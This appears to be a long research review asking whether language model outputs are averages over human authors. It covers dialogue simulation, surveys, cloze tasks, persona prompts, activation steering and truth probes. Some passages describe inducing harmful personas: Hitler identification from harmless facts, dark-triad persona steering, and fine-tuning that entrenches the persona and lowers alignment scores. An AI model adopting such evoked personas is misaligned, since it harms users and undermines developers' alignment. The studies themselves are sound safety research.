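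A model that matched the frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. Researchers usually check whether the model prefers the correct answer to a single wrong answer, but this can mislead. If a problem has ten possible wrong answers, a model with no overall preference for correctness might give the correct answer 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, and it would still favor the correct answer in every comparison. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers his generator can produce.

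By this measure, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent against random errors, but it showed no preference against a consistent false rule, giving the correct solution 49 per cent. Models up to 36 times larger gave the correct solution 54 to 57 per cent against random errors and about 50 per cent against the consistent rule.

When the false rule appeared in 80 per cent of the solutions, the model favoured it in 90 per cent of comparisons. But the model favoured the correct solution, by 56 to 44, over one consistent rule that got only the first multiplication in a problem wrong. He has no explanation for this.

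When the errors are random, models favour the truth by nine points more than the mixture formula predicts. This departure is small, and it disappears when the errors follow a rule. Krestnikov first thought that models prefer answers they can store compactly, which resembles the argument that a network would keep one estimate of an eclipse's time. He ran two experiments to look for this preference and now says that neither found it. The results don't refute the eclipse argument, because each of his problems had one correct solution and one wrong one rather than thousands of independent witnesses, but they leave it without direct support from this kind of experiment.

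### From small worlds to ordinary text

In these experiments an error affects only the problem in which it occurs. In real life, a false rule for multiplication would soon give shopkeepers, engineers and astronomers results that disagreed with other things people had written down. A large model is trained on text with many such connections, and they might favour the truth in a way that 5,000 separate exercises can't. Krestnikov tried something closer to ordinary text by changing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example turning every "France" into "Japan". The models showed no preference for the originals. But a consistent change of names leaves the facts in a paragraph connected as before, so these errors were hard to detect.

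Hidden variables are also easy to find in small worlds. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a more realistic setting. While an existing language model wrote ordinary English, Jerpelea pushed its activations towards one of eight unrelated features, changing the feature about every 20 tokens. He then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents. An ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was produced could identify the current feature 76 per cent of the time. A linear readout from the new model's activations identified it 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random guess. The readout's R² for the ideal observer's probabilities was 0.49, about half of what Ray and colleagues found.

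The new model was therefore tracking the hidden variable, but imperfectly. Some of its success came from the eight features occurring in normal English, since a model trained on ordinary text from the same source, without the pushes, also beat chance. The planted variable gave little evidence per token, and it changed within a document, so it resembled an author's mood more than an author's identity. Real authors may be easier to track because they differ in many ways at once, but there are far more than eight authors.

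For a model trained on natural text, nobody has an ideal observer to compare it with. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), any distribution over sequences can be described as the output of some hidden process, so a hidden process that fits a large model's behaviour need not be the one that produced its training text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly addresses this by first testing its search method on a small transformer trained on five known sources at once, a mixture that makes the next token very hard to predict.

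Another approach adds text by a known author to real training documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a program to write short first-person reflections on ordinary documents, following a written set of principles. Researchers insert these reflections into the documents before pretraining. A special marker precedes each reflection, and the same marker later introduces the assistant's replies. The researchers know everything this persona has written, but they can't identify who wrote the rest of the text.

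## How closely pretrained models match human writers

Researchers can compare a pretrained model's output with human writing even when they don't know who wrote its training text. If the model's probabilities are an average over human writers, it should give a high probability to what a person wrote next, and its own text should vary about as much as human text does. Kang and colleagues tested both predictions on conversations.

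### Writing a person's next turn

Researchers took five collections of English dialogue, stopped each conversation just before a person's turn and had language models write that turn eight times. Three come from the internet: Reddit threads and two sets of logs of people chatting with AI systems, WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the other two, participants carry out an assigned task. In MultiWOZ, they look for restaurants and attractions in Cambridge, and in DialOp, they plan a trip with a partner who acts as their assistant.

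The researchers compared seven pretrained models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. They gave each pretrained model the transcript, ending with the next speaker's label, and the model continued it. They instructed each post-trained model to reply as that person.

The first measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. A model that matched human writing exactly would have the same perplexity, on average, for human replies as for its own. The other main measure, MAUVE, compares collections of replies. A separate program converts each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups similar replies together. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the human and model replies are spread identically across the groups.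 The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba.

| Collection | Pretrained: perplexity of human replies | Pretrained: of its own replies | Post-trained: of human replies | Post-trained: of its own replies | MAUVE, pretrained | MAUVE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| WildChat-1M | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
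| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.4 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.0 | 5.7 | 72.2 | 2.7 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| DialOp | 11.9 | 10.3 | 144.0 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The post-trained model has a low perplexity on its own replies and a very high one on human replies. Kang and colleagues describe the pretrained models' two perplexities as nearly equal, which overstates how close they are. On Reddit, the pretrained model's perplexity is 13.3 on human replies and 21.2 on its own. No predictor can beat the true frequencies on average, so a perfect predictor of the human replies would have a perplexity of at most 13.3, which means the model's replies vary more than people's. This reasoning fails if the model was trained on the same human replies. Some of them may have been in the training text, since the Reddit threads and chat logs were public before most of these models came out.

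Similar perplexities for human replies and a model's own replies are also weak evidence that the model matches human writers. On Reddit, the post-trained version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model has perplexities of 13.4 for human replies and 10.4 for its own, which are closer together than the pretrained version's 10.7 and 17.2. The perplexity of human replies is a better guide, because it falls as a model gets closer to the human distribution. It was lower for the pretrained model in all thirty comparisons in the full results, which cover six of the model pairs on all five collections. Part of the difference between pretrained and post-trained models may come from their different prompts.

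The MAUVE scores vary more. The pretrained models with more than 10 billion parameters scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the three internet collections, but Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller pretrained model from Meta, scored 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The pretrained models scored 0.62 to 0.71 on one of the two task collections and 0.46 to 0.64 on the other, and on MultiWOZ two post-trained Qwen models scored higher than their pretrained versions. People in the task dialogues pursue a written goal over many turns, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models tend to lose track of such goals and sometimes go off topic.

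MAUVE also ignores the conversation that each reply belongs to, so a model could score well by producing the right mix of replies in the wrong conversations. Individual dialogues are better evidence of whether replies fit their context. In one DialOp conversation, the assistant asks how the traveller is doing. The real traveller and the pretrained model both said they were fine. The post-trained model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating, because its instructions listed those preferences. Across such dialogues, a labelling program counted 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn from post-trained models, 0.9 to 1.2 from pretrained models and 0.9 from people.

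### Binding the model to one speaker

A mixture over all writers isn't much use for simulating one of them, so Kang and colleagues "bind" the model to a speaker by giving it a short sample of that person's dialogue. The sample shifts the mixture weights towards authors who would have written it. Earlier work used long life stories instead. Researchers who need the simulated speaker's age or politics can ask for them afterwards, which Kang and colleagues say does no harm.

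In one Reddit example, someone complains about being bad at a video game, writing in lower case with hardly any punctuation. The pretrained Mistral model continued with "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better", which suits both the person's style and their complaint. But the experiments don't compare a model given a speaker's dialogue with one given none or someone else's, so a good continuation may reflect the subject and tone of the thread rather than anything about the speaker.

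In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and measured how well models predicted each response. In one experiment, participants pressed a key to show whether "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" was a real word. Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, changed the accuracy of the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

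The result is evidence against binding by description, as Kang and colleagues would expect. It does not rule out binding by example, because each transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses, which may have given the model any information the added facts could provide.

Binz and colleagues also confirm that pretrained models predict people better than post-trained ones, though the average difference is small, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the pretrained models improved. Pretraining alone doesn't match the human distribution. Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from some of the experiments, was 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting responses in experiments it wasn't trained on.

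### Guessing the next word

Psychologists have long asked people to complete sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The share of people who give a particular word is that word's cloze probability, and it seems that a model's next-token distribution should match these probabilities.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used 2,687 openings of English passages, each completed by about 40 people. They measured the share of probability that would have to move to turn a model's distribution into the human one. The average was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the much larger pretrained model BLOOM, and 0.76 for ChatGPT. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42, so a model could not be expected to get near zero. GPT-2 did worst where many continuations were plausible. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60 per cent of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to bring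 its distances into line with the human distances.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used at least 100 human responses to each of 3,085 sentences. The largest model they tested, a pretrained Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, gave probabilities that had a correlation of 0.49 with the human ones. Larger models generally did better, but all of them gave people's answers too little probability. Words that three out of four people wrote received a probability of about 0.25. The true shortfall is probably larger, because they counted only the first token of each word, which can only overstate the word's probability. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, found that a smaller Pythia model ranked people's most common answer first only 28 per cent of the time.

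These are poor matches, but guessing a word is a different task from writing one. Suppose that in ordinary text the sentence about bees continues with "hive" 40 per cent of the time, and with "swarm" and "nest" 30 per cent each. If everyone in the experiment names the likeliest word, "hive" has a cloze probability of 1, while a perfect predictor of text gives it 0.4. Not everyone guesses this way, but any tendency to do so produces the kind of shortfall that Jacobs and Grobol found. They suggest that people don't choose words just in proportion to how readily they come to mind. The experiments therefore give only weak evidence against the mixture view, which concerns what people write.

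The human data are also coarse. With 40 people, a word that 1 per cent of the population would choose gets a measured probability of either zero or at least 2.5 per cent. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) finds less agreement between models and people on improbable words, and suggests that this is partly because human responses are sparse. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) find that model probabilities predict the effort of processing a word better than cloze probabilities do, and give this low resolution as one reason.

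### Answering surveys

Surveys are a better test in one respect, because respondents report their own opinions instead of guessing what someone else would say. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 questions about economic issues that the Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2019. It tested three pretrained models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. Each model wrote 100 free-form replies to each question as an interview participant, and another language model sorted the replies into Pew's four answer options. In some runs, the participant had first said something like "I am a Democrat".

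On the measure that Ilia and Aziz used, the pretrained models' distributions differed from the real ones by 0.25 to 0.27, and the post-trained models' by 0.37 to 0.46. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options gives 0.27, so the pretrained models were hardly better than an even spread on this measure. They did clearly better on a measure that penalises an answer less if it is close to the right one on the scale, where they beat the even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons.

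The pretrained models were better at reproducing how groups differ. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between the answers of each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The distances between the pretrained models' simulated groups fell in much the same order as those in the real data, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but were about 30 per cent too small. Post-trained models roughly doubled the distances, as if each simulated respondent were a caricature of the group.

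The researchers also asked the models to write down the percentages. Post-trained models were generally better at this, and Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable assistant, had an error of only 0.14. Two of the three pretrained models also had lower error with written percentages than with simulated answers, but all three did worse with written percentages on the measure that accounts for the scale. A model can therefore have information about a population that its simulated answers don't fully reflect.

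The match is also limited because Pew samples adults, whereas pretraining text favours prolific writers, and nobody has measured how far the two differ for a given model. The study covers four political groups, Protestants and people with upper incomes. None of these groups is obviously scarce online, so the results don't show how well a model represents people who seldom write in public. The models' training text also runs to 2024 or 2025, at least five years after the survey. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the largest current systems because the developers don't release the pretrained versions.

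### Where writing departs from the world

A model that matches human text also reproduces its distortions, such as the preference for "heads". *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives another example, green bananas, taken from a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 bananas are yellow and 500 are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1 per cent of the yellow ones and 30 per cent of the green ones. The text then contains 95 yellow bananas and 150 green ones. Given that a colour comes next, a perfect predictor assigns green a probability of 61 per cent, although only 5 per cent of the bananas are green.

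Two different networks could produce that 61 per cent. One might store only how often writers use each colour word for bananas. The other might store the colours of bananas and how often writers mention each colour, then calculate the same figure from them. Their samples would be identical, so they would have the same perplexity and the same MAUVE score on any collection. A close match with human text is good evidence that the output follows what people write, but it is not evidence that the network lacks a separate estimate of the world state.

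TruthfulQA, published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The best model they tested answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The mixture view explains the effect of size well, since a better predictor of text should also be better at predicting what believers in a myth write. But TruthfulQA doesn't record how often people write each falsehood, so it also can't show whether models repeat them as often as people do.

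The benchmark is now a weaker test even of truthfulness. Its questions and correct answers have been public for five years, so the pretraining data of recent models may include them. A high score today could come from memorized answers, from post-training that rewards accuracy or, as Joshi and colleagues suspected, from a tendency to contradict the question.

According to Kang and colleagues, pretrained models still reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. They give no figures. They report that models find it hard to "unknow" things, so a simulated person with little education tends to know too much. One possible reason is that encyclopedias and textbooks are over-represented in the training text. If so, the model may be predicting that text correctly, but the text doesn't represent the population. Another possible reason is that the model uses the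 same store of facts for every simulated author, including authors who should not know them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to count how often people of a given kind make the error in the training text and compare that with the model's rate. The developers of Olmo, one of the model families that Binz and colleagues tested, publish their training data, so the count is possible for at least some models.

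## How prompts and personas shift the probabilities

Comparing a model's output with human text can't show whether the model stores the colours of bananas or only how often writers mention them. Researchers learn more by changing the prompt, because they choose what the added text is about and can see its effect on the answer.

Text added to a prompt can reveal something about the writer without bearing on the claim in question. Adding such text should change the probability of "yes" if that probability is an average over authors, because the text changes the mixture weights, but not if the probability is a credence about the claim.

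| What the added text is about | A mixture over authors | A credence about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Moves | Moves |
| Only the writer | Moves | Stays the same |
| Neither | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The bottom row matters because irrelevant text can change a model's answers. If a remark about the weather shifts an answer as much as a remark about the writer does, the shift isn't evidence of a mixture.

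A speaker's identity can be evidence about a claim, as with the oncologist's patient, but Bayes' rule limits when this justifies a shift in probability. The complaint about calibrating a detector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.62 to 0.81 by making it more likely that the author was a physicist. The odds of "yes", meaning its probability divided by the probability of "no", rose from 1.6 to 4.3. As a change of credence, this is reasonable only if people are about 2.6 times as likely to write the complaint when the answer is yes as when it is no. That might be true if the question is about the detector, but it is unlikely if the question is about history.

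### Examples and steering in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula for how far a prompt should move a model towards a persona. They study two ways of changing a model's behaviour without retraining it. In-context learning puts examples in the prompt, and activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers, the steering vector, to the network's internal activations while it runs. They compute a persona's steering vector by subtracting the network's average activations on answers that don't fit the persona from its average activations on answers that do.

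Their main experiments use the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contains up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", all answered as one persona would. The five personas are a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona just by agreeing with everything. The researchers then ask a new question and measure the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

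The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a number that reflects the strength of the evidence, so on a log scale each piece of evidence is an addition. If p is the weight on the persona, Bigelow and colleagues propose

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here b is the starting value, before any examples or steering. Applying the steering vector with strength m adds a·m regardless of the prompt, so they treat steering as a change in the model's prior probability for the persona. The last term is the evidence from N examples. They also assume that the persona always gives its own answer and that everyone else gives the opposite answer, so the persona's weight equals the probability of the answer that fits it.

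To see what follows, let b be −4.6, γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let steering add 2. (These values are made up for illustration.)

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability of the persona's answer | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −2.6 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 16 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 3.4 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The log-odds rise by 2 with each row, but the probability rises by 6 percentage points between the top two rows and by 45 between 16 and 36 examples. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly as evidence builds up smoothly, without any sudden event inside the network. Steering makes this change happen earlier, so the persona's answer becomes the more likely one after about 7 examples instead of about 21.

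The formula fits well. Bigelow and colleagues estimated its four constants from some steering strengths and used them to predict the model's probabilities at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. For the number of examples at which the persona takes over, the correlation was 0.97. Models from Alibaba and Google gave similar results, as did a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The fit was looser, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

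It also has limits, most of which the researchers report themselves. Very strong steering pushes the probability back towards 0.5, however many examples the prompt contains. Steering also had no clear effect on one small Microsoft model, phi-4-mini. The derivation assumes that the directions for different concepts hardly overlap, but *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also changed its estimates of anger in a story.

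The formula is also not quite Bayes' rule. If the examples were independent given the persona, each would add the same amount to the log-odds, and α would be zero. Bigelow and colleagues include α because earlier experiments had shown that later examples count for less. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable constants can also fit a wide range of data. The strongest evidence is that the effects of steering and examples add together, since the formula would not have fitted if the two had interfered with each other.

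These experiments cover only half of the test. The question "Is this something you would say?" is about the speaker, so the experiments don't test whether the model's credence in a claim about the world stays the same when the persona changes. The results do show that something like a mixture weight on a persona governs the answers, and that this weight changes roughly as the theory predicts.

### Harmless facts that evoke a character

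In those experiments, the examples showed the same behaviour that the researchers then measured. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, used examples that did not show it. Their prompts contain questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, including his birthplace ("I was born in Austria near the German border"), favourite music and daily habits, without naming him. Each fact is harmless and would fit many people, but together they identify Hitler.

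They tried this on Llama 3.3 70B, asking each test question in a fresh conversation. The share of replies in which the model identified itself as Hitler rose with the number of facts along an S-shaped curve, steepest at about six facts. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues fitted the curve well. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off at about 90 per cent.

The model's answers to unrelated questions changed at the same point. Another model scored these answers from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the values developers want. With 32 facts in the prompt, Llama's score on five questions fell to between 20 and 30, and GPT-4.1's fell to between 70 and 80. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74, partly because many of those questions had little to do with the persona. A mixture over authors predicts this pattern, because biographical facts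 are evidence about who is speaking, not about ethics, and evidence about the author changes the answers on several subjects at once.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models. The models adopted a persona's identity at least half of the time after seeing 3 to 10 facts about it. They fully adopted harmless personas while giving almost no harmful answers, but with harmful personas they expressed the persona's characteristic views in up to 80 per cent of replies to unrelated questions. The change in a model's answers evidently depends on whom the facts describe, and a long list of personal facts doesn't degrade the answers in general.

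The character has to be familiar, though. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no persona, even with 90 entries. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same kind of prompt for fifteen historical figures and got an average adoption rate of 50 per cent with 32 facts. The rate was 80 to 100 per cent for the more famous figures and zero for some obscure ones. In mixture terms, facts can raise the weight of an author the model can already imitate, but a few dozen may not be enough to construct a new one.

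Berczi and colleagues also tried to reverse the process. They trained GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then gave it examples of an ordinary assistant's answers, such as a statement that it has no physical form. After two passes through the training data, the model identified itself as Hitler 71 per cent of the time, and the examples recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment score. After five passes, it identified itself as Hitler 99 per cent of the time, and the examples recovered 14 per cent. The difference makes sense in terms of log-odds, because going from 71 to 99 per cent raises them from 0.9 to 4.6, and contrary evidence must cancel the full amount.

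Early in training, the first four to eight contrary examples made the persona more likely, even though their content pointed to an ordinary assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer layout matched the training data, and that this match at first outweighed the content of the answers. If they are right, the layout alone acted as evidence about the speaker.

A reader who tried to repeat the experiment reported that Llama often remarked on the pattern in the questions instead of answering in character. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that a persona evoked by a prompt is "largely role-play". The model infers that the user wants a certain character and supplies it. On this account the model still infers an author, but that author is an assistant playing Hitler. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model's view of any fact has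 changed.

The biographical facts might still carry some evidence about the test questions, so *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* uses nonsense questions unrelated in meaning to the behaviour under test. Each has only two possible answers, so a reply provides at most one bit of information. The prompts contain the same questions and differ only in the answers, yet the models infer something about the persona behind the answers and act on it when later answering questions about safety. The nonsense answers show which persona has been speaking but give no evidence about the safety questions themselves.

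### Personas and factual accuracy

Questions with known answers allow a more direct test. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine post-trained models personas and measured their accuracy on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some personas specified only a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour. These details are irrelevant to a geometry problem, so a model that answered from its credences would score the same with or without them. In the worst cases, such details lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

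Luz de Araujo and colleagues report the worst result among the twelve names and six colours on each task, and the worst of eighteen will usually fall a little below the baseline by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 30 points, but it isn't clear that a mixture over authors explains it either. Liking green is almost unrelated to mathematical ability, so the weights on good and bad mathematicians should hardly change. It seems at least as likely that the unfamiliar instructions disrupted the model, as in the table's bottom row.

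Personas with relevant attributes test the mixture account more sharply, because it predicts the direction of the change. A model told that it is uneducated should do worse than one told that it has a graduate degree, and a model told that it is an expert in algebra should do better at algebra than one told that it is an expert in law. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that education, specialisation and a matching field sometimes raised accuracy, but the effects were often inconsistent or negligible. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject either helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. When told that it was a very narrow expert, one of Google's Gemma models got significantly worse on 22 per cent of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

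Post-training may be one reason, since developers reward correct answers and the reward may apply under nearly any persona. A short label may also be weak evidence about an author; Binz and colleagues found that facts about participants barely improved predictions of their responses. Whatever the reason, these results don't fit well with a simple picture in which a prompt picks out an author and the model answers with that author's knowledge.

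Steering gives similar results. *Persona Matters* (2026) measured how much steering a model towards a personality trait changed the quality of its short answers, as judged by GPT-5.2. The effect was largest on questions that asked for literary analysis and close to zero on factual science questions, such as one about how substances cross a cell membrane. Qwen3-32B showed no significant effects, although the smaller Qwen3-4B was strongly affected. A persona can evidently change how a model writes and argues without much change in its factual accuracy.

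In all these studies the persona belongs to the model. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the persona to the user instead. Before asking a question such as where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the user might say that she is an aspiring shipbroker, a medical historian, or a conspiracy theorist who believes that powerful institutions have doctored historical records. To make sure the correct answer didn't depend on who was asking, the researchers used five sets of questions with verifiable answers and kept only those that two classifiers both judged to be objective. They found that the description of the user affected whether several then-current models, including versions of Claude, Llama and DeepSeek's R1, answered correctly.

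The result fits a mixture if the mixture covers the audience as well as the author. People write differently for schoolchildren and for specialists, and a text that opens with a conspiracy theorist's question may well continue with a conspiracy theorist's answer. The shipbroker case is harder to explain this way, since nothing about shipping suggests a wrong answer to a question about a biologist. Here too, the description may distract the model.

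### When a shift is a sensible response to evidence

Researchers can measure how much a model's confidence changes when the added text doesn't describe a person. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of accompanying passage, asked each model to write down its confidence in its answer, and checked whether the answer was right. A passage that supports the answer should raise confidence, and an irrelevant one should not change it. The table shows the results for science questions.

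| Accompanying passage | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Supports the right answer | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| States falsehoods | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Belongs to another question | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Both models responded sensibly to the supporting passage. But an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 14 points, far more than a false passage did. Since the irrelevant passage didn't describe a speaker, a shift of this size doesn't by itself show that a model is averaging over authors. Studies of persona prompts therefore need a comparison with text of the same length that doesn't describe anyone.

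The drop in confidence may be more reasonable than it looks. The researchers averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and an irrelevant passage can change that answer. In one of their illustrations, a passage about a flat tyre leads the model to answer "tire" to a question about cells, with a confidence of 0.1, which is reasonably low for a wrong answer of that kind. When the passages came from an entirely different set of questions, confidence and accuracy moved back towards their levels without any passage. One explanation is that in exam-like text a passage on the same subject normally contains the answer, so a model trained on such text tends to draw its answer from the passage.

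Kim, Kim and Thorne also varied how reliable the evidence appeared, for example by attributing it to a reputable source or to an anonymous post. Here, information about the speaker is evidence about the claim, so a credence should respond to it. Across four such contrasts, which also covered detail, recency and the use of experiments, stronger evidence raised the confidence that models wrote down and the share of repeated samples that agreed, but it didn't reliably raise token probabilities. So the measure closest to the next-token distribution was the least sensitive to a speaker's credibility, at least in these two older models.

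Long conversations mix all three kinds of text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a task that filled the context with text, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases after debating a moral dilemma or a request that raised safety concerns with another model, and in 72.7 per cent after another model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position in about a quarter of cases, both after debate and after persuasion. When the models read political books and articles instead, Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. The models' choices also shifted in tasks where picking a tool implied a position, though not always by the same amount as their stated views.

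Whether these are defects depends on what the text contained. Someone who changes their mind after ten rounds of argument may be reasoning well, and a moral dilemma has no agreed answer to check against. We therefore can't tell from the persuasion results whether a model is weighing the arguments or starting to imitate the other side. A political book has the same ambiguity, because it contains reasons and also shows what kind of person is writing.

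Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of specific information from that of wider framing by masking the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 per cent of cases after reading unmasked conservative material, and in 83 to 90 per cent of cases when they masked between 10 and 200 sentences. They conclude that the wider framing matters more than specific information about the topic, which would suit the mixture view. But Grok 4 also changed its position in 90 per cent of cases after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences, which carry both the arguments and the author's politics. The masked version keeps plenty of general argument, since a case for limited government bears on gun control without mentioning guns. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds sentences similar in meaning to the topic, which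 need not be the ones that provide evidence about it.

The experiments with names, users' self-descriptions and nonsense answers deal better with the objection that a speaker's identity can be evidence about the answer, because none of those cues has a plausible connection with it. But each experiment lacks something that the full test needs. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* matches its prompts closely but tests conduct rather than belief in a claim. Akpinar and colleagues test factual claims, but a change in accuracy doesn't show whether the model adopted another author's answer or its answers merely became less reliable. A stronger experiment would pair factual questions with matched nonsense answers from informed and uninformed authors. It would then check whether the probabilities of "yes" moved towards each author's known answers, by amounts that a single set of mixture weights could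 explain.

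## Probes that separate a character's beliefs from the truth

When a persona changes a model's answer, it may change only what the model writes, or it may also change the model's internal estimate of the facts. Prompt experiments can't distinguish these cases because they measure only the answer. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the estimate directly, usually with a truth probe, and check whether it changes with the persona.

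### How a truth probe works

As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and a truth probe turns one such list into a single score. To train a probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations at its last token in one chosen layer. They then fit a logistic regression:

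$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is as close as possible to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. A simpler method averages the activations for the true statements, subtracts the average for the false ones and uses the difference as w. With either method, the most important test is whether the probe works on new kinds of statement. Researchers often measure this by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

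Since p lies between 0 and 1, it is tempting to read it as the model's credence. But it is the probe's confidence in a label, and it depends on how the researchers fitted the probe. If they penalise large weights more heavily, for example, every p moves towards the middle although nothing in the network has changed. Scores also shift when the same statement appears in a chat instead of on its own. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore place many of their scores on a calibrated scale:

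$$c = \frac{z - \bar z_{\text{false}}}{\bar z_{\text{true}} - \bar z_{\text{false}}}$$

The bars denote averages over known false and known true statements. If false statements average −2 and true ones average 2, a statement that scores −0.4 gets 0.4 on this scale. It lies two-fifths of the way from the false average to the true average, but this is not a credence of 40 per cent.

### What a character in a story believes

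Psychologists test whether children understand other minds by telling them stories in which a character holds a false belief. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave similar stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement such as "The pitcher contains almond milk" follows the story. It has one label for whether it is true in the story and another for whether Noor believes it.

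Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes for each label on every attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were over 80 per cent accurate. Noor believes the "almond" statement if she saw the swap and the "oat" statement if she didn't. A linear probe that could read only which milk the statement named and whether Noor saw the swap would get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 per cent. Since the best probes did better than this, the network had probably already combined these two facts.

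The researchers then shifted the activations in the direction associated with a false statement that Noor believes. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Random shifts had little effect. The results were weaker for a model from DeepSeek. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories in which it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The shift seems mostly to have made it favour the answer that fits a character who doesn't know the truth.

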